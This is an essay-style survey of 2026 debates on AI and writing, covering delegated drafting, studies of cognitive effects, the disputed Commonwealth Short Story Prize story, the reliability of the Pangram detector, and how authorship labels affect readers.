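Daniel Kodsi, the editor of the Philosophers' Magazine, doubts that it matters much who first produced a sentence. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) quotes him at length before replying. Kodsi says that writers have always relied on editors, style guides and stock phrases, and that AI is another such aid. He argues that because writing is meant to communicate, readers should first ask whether a text is true or useful. In scholarship too, he thinks the research matters rather than the researcher.

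Inframethodology, a blog about academic writing, answers that good results would circulate without journals, and that scholars publish so that competent colleagues can find their mistakes. An author who has composed each paragraph has had to connect every claim to its support, so when a critic refutes one claim, the author can see which others depend on it. Someone who has only approved a generated paper may not know which other claims to give up. Neither side mentions Leslie, but the reply helps explain why he might be right about essays even if Kodsi is right about instruction leaflets. An essayist may have to answer questions about the argument, while a leaflet only has to be correct.

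In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economist Johan Fourie (2026) makes the strongest case for delegation, partly because he concedes that authors discover the details and flaws of an argument by writing it out. Fourie, who isn't arguing against Leslie in particular, says that writing produces both a manuscript and the judgement its author will have next year, and that AI can improve the manuscript while harming the judgement. He splits writing into seven tasks, including putting settled content into grammatical form, generating alternative versions and deciding what the evidence supports, and argues that only some of them can safely be given to a machine.

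In part of his case, he treats an argument as a search among possible versions. Suppose each version takes three hours to write and one hour to assess, and its quality is a random number between 0 and 1. In twelve hours, an author can try three versions, and the best will average 0.75. If drafting takes no time, the author can try twelve, and the best will average about 0.92. The time needed for assessment still limits how many versions the author can try.

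Fourie notes that the result holds only if generated drafts come from the same range of quality as handwritten ones and are no harder to judge. It also depends on how much the drafts vary. Karouzos and colleagues found that sixteen stories from a fully trained chatbot amounted to fewer than three effectively different ones. If twelve generated drafts were worth only two independent attempts, the best would average 0.67, and the author would do better writing by hand. The author's own three attempts would also resemble each other, so the gap may be smaller, but a dozen drafts from one chatbot are probably worth much less than a dozen independent ones.

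The gain is clearer for people writing in a second language. Fourie imagines a researcher with good data who needs three hours to write a page of publishable English, compared with one hour for a native speaker. A chatbot can save her most of that extra time without changing her evidence. Leslie's rule is unusually easy for him to follow because he writes in his first language for a living.

Fourie warns against asking a chatbot for a draft too early. He describes a historian with two explanations for an archive, a familiar one and a rival that accounts for an awkward document. If she asks for a draft before stating the problem herself, she will probably get a well-written version of the familiar explanation and spend her time improving it. Leslie makes a very similar complaint about the draft that squats in front of him. Fourie recommends that authors write their own account first and delegate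 the language afterwards, which is roughly what Leslie does when he has a finished piece checked or condensed. Unlike Leslie, Fourie also used Claude and OpenAI's Codex for drafting, as well as for revision.

Some people would not delegate even the later stages. The newsletter The Household of Letters, which cites Leslie, but for a post about putting together scissors, argues that even transcription isn't purely mechanical and that good thinkers need the strength to attend to tedious work. This is partly true, because changing a word can expose a change of meaning. But the argument would also rule out Leslie's spell-checks, and the researcher spending three hours on a page might reasonably ask how much of that time she spends thinking about her evidence.

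### Do people who delegate writing get worse at thinking?

The investor Brad Feld (2026) agrees that writing forces people to think, but rejects the advice never to delegate it. He points to the same worry in Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which a king predicts that writing itself will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. The king was partly right, as Fourie says, because people had less reason to train their memories once they could write things down. In return they could build arguments too long to hold in the head, and delegated drafting would need to offer a comparable benefit.

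Students risk never acquiring the skill. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Willison (2026) quotes, calls writing assignments "gym tasks" because students need the exercise, even though the world doesn't need more policy memos. He expects their critical thinking to atrophy without that exercise.

The best-known experiment is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays in three sessions while wearing caps that recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

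Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which the researchers swapped the conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT and now wrote unaided showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had practised writing alone, which Kosmyna and colleagues took as a sign of "cognitive debt". But each group had only nine people, and the former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the study. Lower brain activity during an easier task also isn't damage. Participants' failure to quote their own essays is more useful to Leslie, since it suggests that many had never really composed their sentences. This supports his claim that the thinking doesn't happen, but it is little evidence of whether people lose the ability to do it.

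Yizhou Fan and colleagues tested learning more directly in *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (2025). They had 117 university students write an essay and then revise it with ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of checking tools or no help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays most, but they learned about as much about the subject as the other groups and applied it about as well. These students had written their own drafts first, as Fourie recommends, so the result fits his view that the order matters.

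Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a clearer loss, though in mathematics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), they gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with practice problems. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam sat unaided. A version designed to give hints largely avoided the harm. Their experiment was much larger than the MIT one and measured what students could do afterwards. Essay writing may differ, but copying an argument probably teaches a student no more than copying a solution.

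Professionals already have the skill, so for them motivation may matter more. Fourie cites four experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025), with 3,562 participants, in which working with a generative model improved people's performance but left them less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. Fourie adds, as his own conjecture, that someone who finds unaided writing duller may do less of it and slowly get worse.

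Leslie says in his first rule that a generated draft would crowd out his own words, not that chatbots would make him a worse thinker. Fourie admits that nobody has tested this crowding out on scholars. The nearest evidence comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that they had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions shifted what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. A complete draft could plausibly have more influence than a few suggested phrases, although a professional writer with firm views may be harder to sway than a volunteer with a passing opinion.

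### Are people starting to talk like chatbots?

Leslie also says that people now spontaneously write and talk like AIs. A study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which Larsson mentions, gives this some support. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues had ChatGPT polish text written by people to find out which words it favoured, then looked for those words in transcripts of about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube. In the eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used words such as "delve", "realm", "meticulous" and "adept" up to about 50 per cent more often than in the three years before.

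Some of those speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. In a later version of the study, the researchers added more than 770,000 episodes of conversational podcasts, where scripts are less common, and still found a rise. This is better evidence than the key-change chart for Leslie's old claim that people imitate machines, because the researchers started with words that ChatGPT uses unusually often and the increase followed its release.

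But the change is small in absolute terms. If a word used to turn up in two talks out of 200, a 50 per cent rise would put it in three, which few listeners would notice. The study also counted single words, while the habits that annoy Leslie on LinkedIn are mostly sentence structures. And people have always picked up vocabulary from what they read. A lecturer who picked up "delve" from a chatbot may still have thought carefully about the rest of the lecture.

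## May 2026 onwards: a disputed prize story and the future of writers

Leslie wrote "Why Writers Should Use AI More" five days after a literary scandal broke. In mid-May 2026 the British literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize on its website. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", credited to the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. On 18 May the writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi said on X that ChatGPT had generated it. Ethan Mollick, an academic who studies AI, agreed the same day in a post that Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reproduces. The AI detector Pangram rated the story 100 per cent machine-written.

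### What the prize and Granta decided

Razmi Farook (2026), director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, replied in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that every shortlisted writer had denied using AI. The Foundation would not put unpublished work through a detector, because of worries about consent and ownership, and said it had to operate on "the principle of trust". Sigrid Rausing (2026), Granta's publisher, said the magazine had no part in choosing the winners. Granta had shown the story to Claude, and the response was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but that a few passages seemed too oddly specific for a model. Rausing added that perhaps we will never know.

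The Foundation then spent a month questioning the regional winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used". Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize as well. He denies using AI. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he says he drew on his childhood in rural Trinidad and wrote six or seven drafts. He says he often dictated to his phone, and polished each line before moving on because he could see only a few at a time.

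Granta's board decided to stop entering outside publishing partnerships, Scroll.in reported. In August the Foundation stood by its verdict but postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January to review its rules, according to The Arthub's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize suspends 2027 edition over 2026 AI issues* (2026).

The Foundation examined drafts that Nazir's first accusers had not seen, so its finding deserves weight. But its statement describes the evidence without reproducing any of it. Dated drafts also show only that a text changed over time, not where its sentences came from. The Caine Prize, an award for African writing, gave more detail when an article in The Atlantic raised the same suspicion about its 2026 winner. According to the prize's *Press* page, an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of the author's drafts, four documents that represented up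 to 27 hours of work. The trustees confirmed that award on 11 November. Nobody has proved in either case that a machine wrote the story.

### Why literary readers might miss machine prose

A month before the Foundation's finding, Leslie wrote that the story was almost certainly ChatGPT's, though he granted that nobody knew for sure. He based this on its combination of metaphors that make no sense, "not x, but y" sentences, too much humming and quiet, and empty solemnity. Any of these can turn up in human fiction, he said, but together they are unmistakable. He took Pangram's score as confirmation, and wondered whether anyone at the prize had talked to Nazir.

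Malin Hay made a similar case on the London Review of Books blog. Liberal England's *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026) reproduces an extract in which she adds subtler signs, such as missing articles ("Sita became obstacle by existing") and violent images that have no force. She also suspects that literary editors may be the worst equipped to notice them.

Sam Leith, in *AI paranoia has come for fiction*, also disliked the story but thought no one could prove its authorship without a confession. He said the supposed giveaways are rhetorical devices that go back to Cicero, and that detectors are as questionable as a Magic Eight Ball. He concluded that the Foundation's principle of trust, "wet though it may be", is probably the only one available. He thought the older problem is that few fiction critics can tell good writing from portentous writing, which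 chatbots produce very well. Leslie called this attitude "bewilderingly passive".

Some of the giveaways may just be Caribbean English. Leslie quotes the line "The grove ain't forget", apparently as an example of empty solemnity, but in Trinidad that is an ordinary way to say the grove has not forgotten. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are biased against people who write non-standard English, and a reader in London could easily make the same mistake.

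Leslie thinks the judges reached their verdict because literary people hate AI, seldom read what it writes and so have no feel for it. People in technology saw the problem at once. He therefore wants writers to use chatbots more, though not for drafting. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* independently reaches much the same conclusion.

### Does using chatbots teach people to spot them?

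Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested something close to this. They took 150 short non-fiction articles from American publications and had models write a counterpart to each, with the same title and about the same length. In the first round, nine freelancers read 60 articles and judged whether a human or a model had written each one. Four of the nine either never used chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. They identified 57 per cent of the machine articles but also mistook about 52 per cent of the human ones for machine writing. This was close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used chatbots for writing or editing, identified 93 per cent of the machine articles and misjudged 3 per cent of the human ones.

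Those five then judged all 300 articles, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or told the model to disguise. Their majority vote was wrong about one article.

This supports Leslie's diagnosis better than his remedy. People who used chatbots only for other things were in the group that failed. A novelist who copied Leslie's habit of asking about oxtail stew might learn very little about machine prose. Leslie's passing suggestion to have a model write its own version of a scene from a favourite novel, and then compare the two, is better. It would give novelists the right kind of reading without having the model draft any of their work.

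Even then, the skill may not come from exposure alone. Russell and colleagues found one person who was nearly perfect, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds in work such as editing and copywriting, who may read prose more closely than most people anyway. The skill can also go out of date. One of the five caught at least 87 per cent of the machine articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17 per cent when the researchers switched to o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when they told that model to disguise its prose. The articles were also all non-fiction, and fiction writers have many more reasons to write oddly.

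### How far to trust Pangram

Pangram is a neural network trained to tell human text from machine text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, started with about 28 million human documents, none later than 2021, so hardly any could have been written by a chatbot. They then had a language model write a "synthetic mirror" of some of these documents, on the same subject. *DAMAGE* (2025) gives examples of the prompts. To mirror a restaurant review, the model gets the name of the business, the star rating and the length. To mirror a student essay, it first invents a title for the real essay and then writes a new one under that title. Because the subject and length match, the network has to learn from how the text is written.

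Most such pairs are so easy to tell apart that the network soon stops learning from them. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained network over the pool of human text, picked out the documents it wrongly classified as machine-written, made mirrors of those, and trained it again on these harder pairs.

By their own measurement, it judged 99 per cent of 1,976 documents correctly. Russell and colleagues tested it on their 300 articles, alongside its commercial rival GPTZero and GPT-4o, which they simply prompted to judge the articles.

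| Judge | Machine articles caught | Disguised o1-Pro articles caught | Human articles wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five frequent users | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram | 98% | 90% | 2% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 46.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The last row supports Leslie's complaint about Granta, that a general chatbot is the wrong thing to ask. The second row is hard to reconcile with Leith's remark that detectors constantly produce false positives, at least for Pangram and journalism. But the writer Freddie deBoer complained that Pangram had flagged much of what he wrote before 2019, according to the blog kingcnut.

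On the charge of bias, Emi and Spero report no false alarms on 91 essays by people taking an English-language exam, and a false-alarm rate of 0.09 per cent on 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. But learners' essays are very different from Trinidadian literary prose. The fiction in Emi and Spero's benchmark is not much more similar, since the books came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly out-of-copyright works, and the creative writing mainly from a Reddit forum.

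The prize's past winners provide a better test, though a small one. Leslie reports that Pangram checked every winning story since 2012 and classified all of them as human except one from 2025 and three from 2026. With five winners a year, 55 of those stories came out before ChatGPT existed. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human story in twenty as AI-written, it would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of clearing all 55. Even at that error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging three or more of the five 2026 winners would be roughly 1 in 860.

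So bad luck is a poor explanation for the flags, but a shared cause is harder to rule out. Some of the 55 may have been in Pangram's training data, which would have made them easy to clear. And if literary fashion has moved closer to how chatbots write since 2021, the software could wrongly flag several stories in one year for the same reason. Independent replication would help, because Jenna Russell, who led the 2025 study, now works for Pangram and, according to Scroll.in, reported the results for the prize stories.

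Screening every entry would risk more false accusations than checking five winners. The prize drew 7,806 stories, so a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would mean accusing about 150 honest writers. A clean score is also weak evidence that a person wrote the story, since Pangram missed nearly all the prose from Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

### If no person wrote it

Leslie's largest claim is that "a story that isn't written by a human has no purpose" and can offer only paltry satisfactions to a reader who knows. This claim would hold even if nobody could recognise machine prose. In 2023 he had argued that models could not write a great novel because they recycle what people have already written, an argument that a better model could refute. He now argues that readers have to believe a person wrote a story in order to care about it, and that quality comes second. Because this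 argument depends on who wrote the text, a better model could not refute it.

Leslie's point about "purpose" seems to be that nobody is trying to tell the reader anything. The word is odd, because somebody who prompts a chatbot for a story has a purpose, even if it is only to win money. The historian Dan Cohen (2026) makes the point better in *The Breath of the Author*, though he doesn't mention Leslie. Readers of Elena Ferrante do not know who she is, and many don't want to, but they feel they have spent four novels inside somebody's mind. Cohen expects AI prose to become less clichéd, but he thinks readers will still be bothered by the suspicion that there is no fellow mind behind it.

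Two weeks before the prize essay, *Why Do People Run Marathons, Write Songs, and Do Maths?* (Leslie, 2026) approached the same idea through sport. In April a robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing seven minutes faster than the human record. Leslie was unimpressed, since cars are already faster than people. He thinks people watch marathons because they are fascinated by other people, and want to see strangers attempt something so hard that they can't pretend to be someone they are not.

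But spectators can watch a marathon, whereas readers rarely see a text being written. In 1980 Rosie Ruiz was applauded as the first woman to finish the Boston Marathon, until officials worked out that she had joined the course near the end. Readers are like a crowd that can see only the finish. James O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, argues that reading is no longer enough to establish authorship. If he is right, Leslie's argument protects human writers only where readers have some other way to find out who wrote a text. The Caine Prize will ask for declarations from next year, but Leith thinks all such schemes amount to "Scout's honour".

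Mistaken suspicion also does damage. If a machine wrote "The Serpent in the Grove", at least seven readers and judges cared about it because they believed a person had written it. If Nazir wrote it, the false belief that a machine did has spoiled it for many people. Leslie's account of how beliefs about authorship affect readers fits both cases, but in the second it is a reason not to make confident accusations like his own.

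The critic Henry Oliver replied to Leslie in *The literary world needs to wake up!*, published in The Common Reader. He agrees that literary people should try the technology, but calls Leslie's line about purpose a platitude. He says nobody knows yet what will happen when a great writer trains a model, or when the prose is so good that readers have to accept not knowing whether AI wrote it. He draws a comparison with readers who temporarily gave up Larkin's poems after learning what he was like. The comparison is limited, because Larkin's letters revealed an unpleasant mind and Leslie is worried about there being no mind at all. Oliver's readers disagreed with each other. One had stopped listening to some music they loved after learning that AI had made it, while another thought Leslie's claim had "already been disproven" by all the people who knowingly enjoy AI fiction.

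### What a label changes

Experiments partly support Leslie. The economist Martin Abel described one in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (2025). More than 650 people read the first half of a story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of them knew this, and the researchers told the rest that Brown had written it. Those who knew judged the story more predictable and less authentic, but they were willing to give up as much pay and time as the others to read the ending. Almost 40 per cent of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story written by AI than for one written by a person.

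Porter and Machery found a similar penalty for poems in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). People who thought a machine had written a poem rated it lower than people who thought a poet had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers who were told nothing about authorship tended to prefer the machine's poems to those of well-known poets. Porter and Machery suggest, in a passage kingcnut quotes, that the machine's poems were simpler and so easier for non-experts to follow.

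A label clearly lowers people's opinion of what they read, but "they lose any interest" overstates the effect. Leslie allows for some morbid fascination in these early days, which might explain why Abel's readers wanted the ending. Paying to finish one story is also weak evidence that anybody would buy a second.

Publishers are already acting as if readers will mind AI-generated writing. Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in Britain and cancelled the American edition after readers complained and the detection tool Pangram classified it as 78 per cent AI-generated. The author blames a hired editor. The novelist Lionel Shriver points out that the book had a respectable 3.5 stars on Goodreads.

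### Which writers are safe?

Leslie thinks literary fiction is among the white-collar work best protected from AI, and that if it declines, the causes will be broader than AI. "It's the mathematicians I feel sorry for," he adds, six months before the Riemann proof. But the title of his marathon essay groups maths with running and songwriting. If people do all three for similar reasons, mathematicians will carry on too, as chess players did after computers overtook them.

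The marathon comparison gives novelists little reason to expect that they will be paid for their work. About 60,000 people finished the London Marathon this year, and hardly any of them run for a living.

In *All Hail the Putter-Togetherers*, an essay on scissors, Leslie (2026) expects that where machines do a job well enough, a premium sector will survive in which firms pay exceptionally skilled people well. His example is Ernest Wright, a Sheffield firm whose craftsmen still align each pair of blades by hand. It went into administration in 2018, and new owners have made it profitable again. But a premium sector can thrive even after nearly everyone has left the trade. Sheffield once had at least sixty scissors manufacturers employing thousands of people, and now it has two.

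Novelists are gloomier than Leslie. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain and 74 people who work in publishing for *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025). Of the novelists, 51 per cent thought AI likely to replace their work entirely, 39 per cent said it had already cut their income, and 85 per cent expected it to do so in future. These are fears and self-reports, and novelists worried about AI may have been keener to answer. Writers also can't easily tell why a book earned less.

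The survey does fit Leslie's view on one point. Respondents thought genre writers were in the most danger: 66 per cent called romance authors extremely threatened, 61 per cent said the same of thriller writers and 60 per cent of crime writers. Romance readers often choose books by plot device, such as enemies who become lovers, from what New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) calls a menu of tropes. Readers who choose this way may care less about whose mind is behind the book.

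Literary novelists are less separate from the rest of the trade than the moat suggests, because few of them make a living from their novels. Lvovsky observes in *Imagination aligned* that "professional" describes a livelihood, not literary quality. The median British author earned about £7,000 in 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected this. Many supplement their income with copywriting or ghostwriting, and some of Collett's respondents said that this work was already becoming scarce. A client who wants a product description doesn't need to believe that a fellow mind wrote it. A novelist could therefore keep every reader who cares about human authorship and still lose the job that paid for the writing time.
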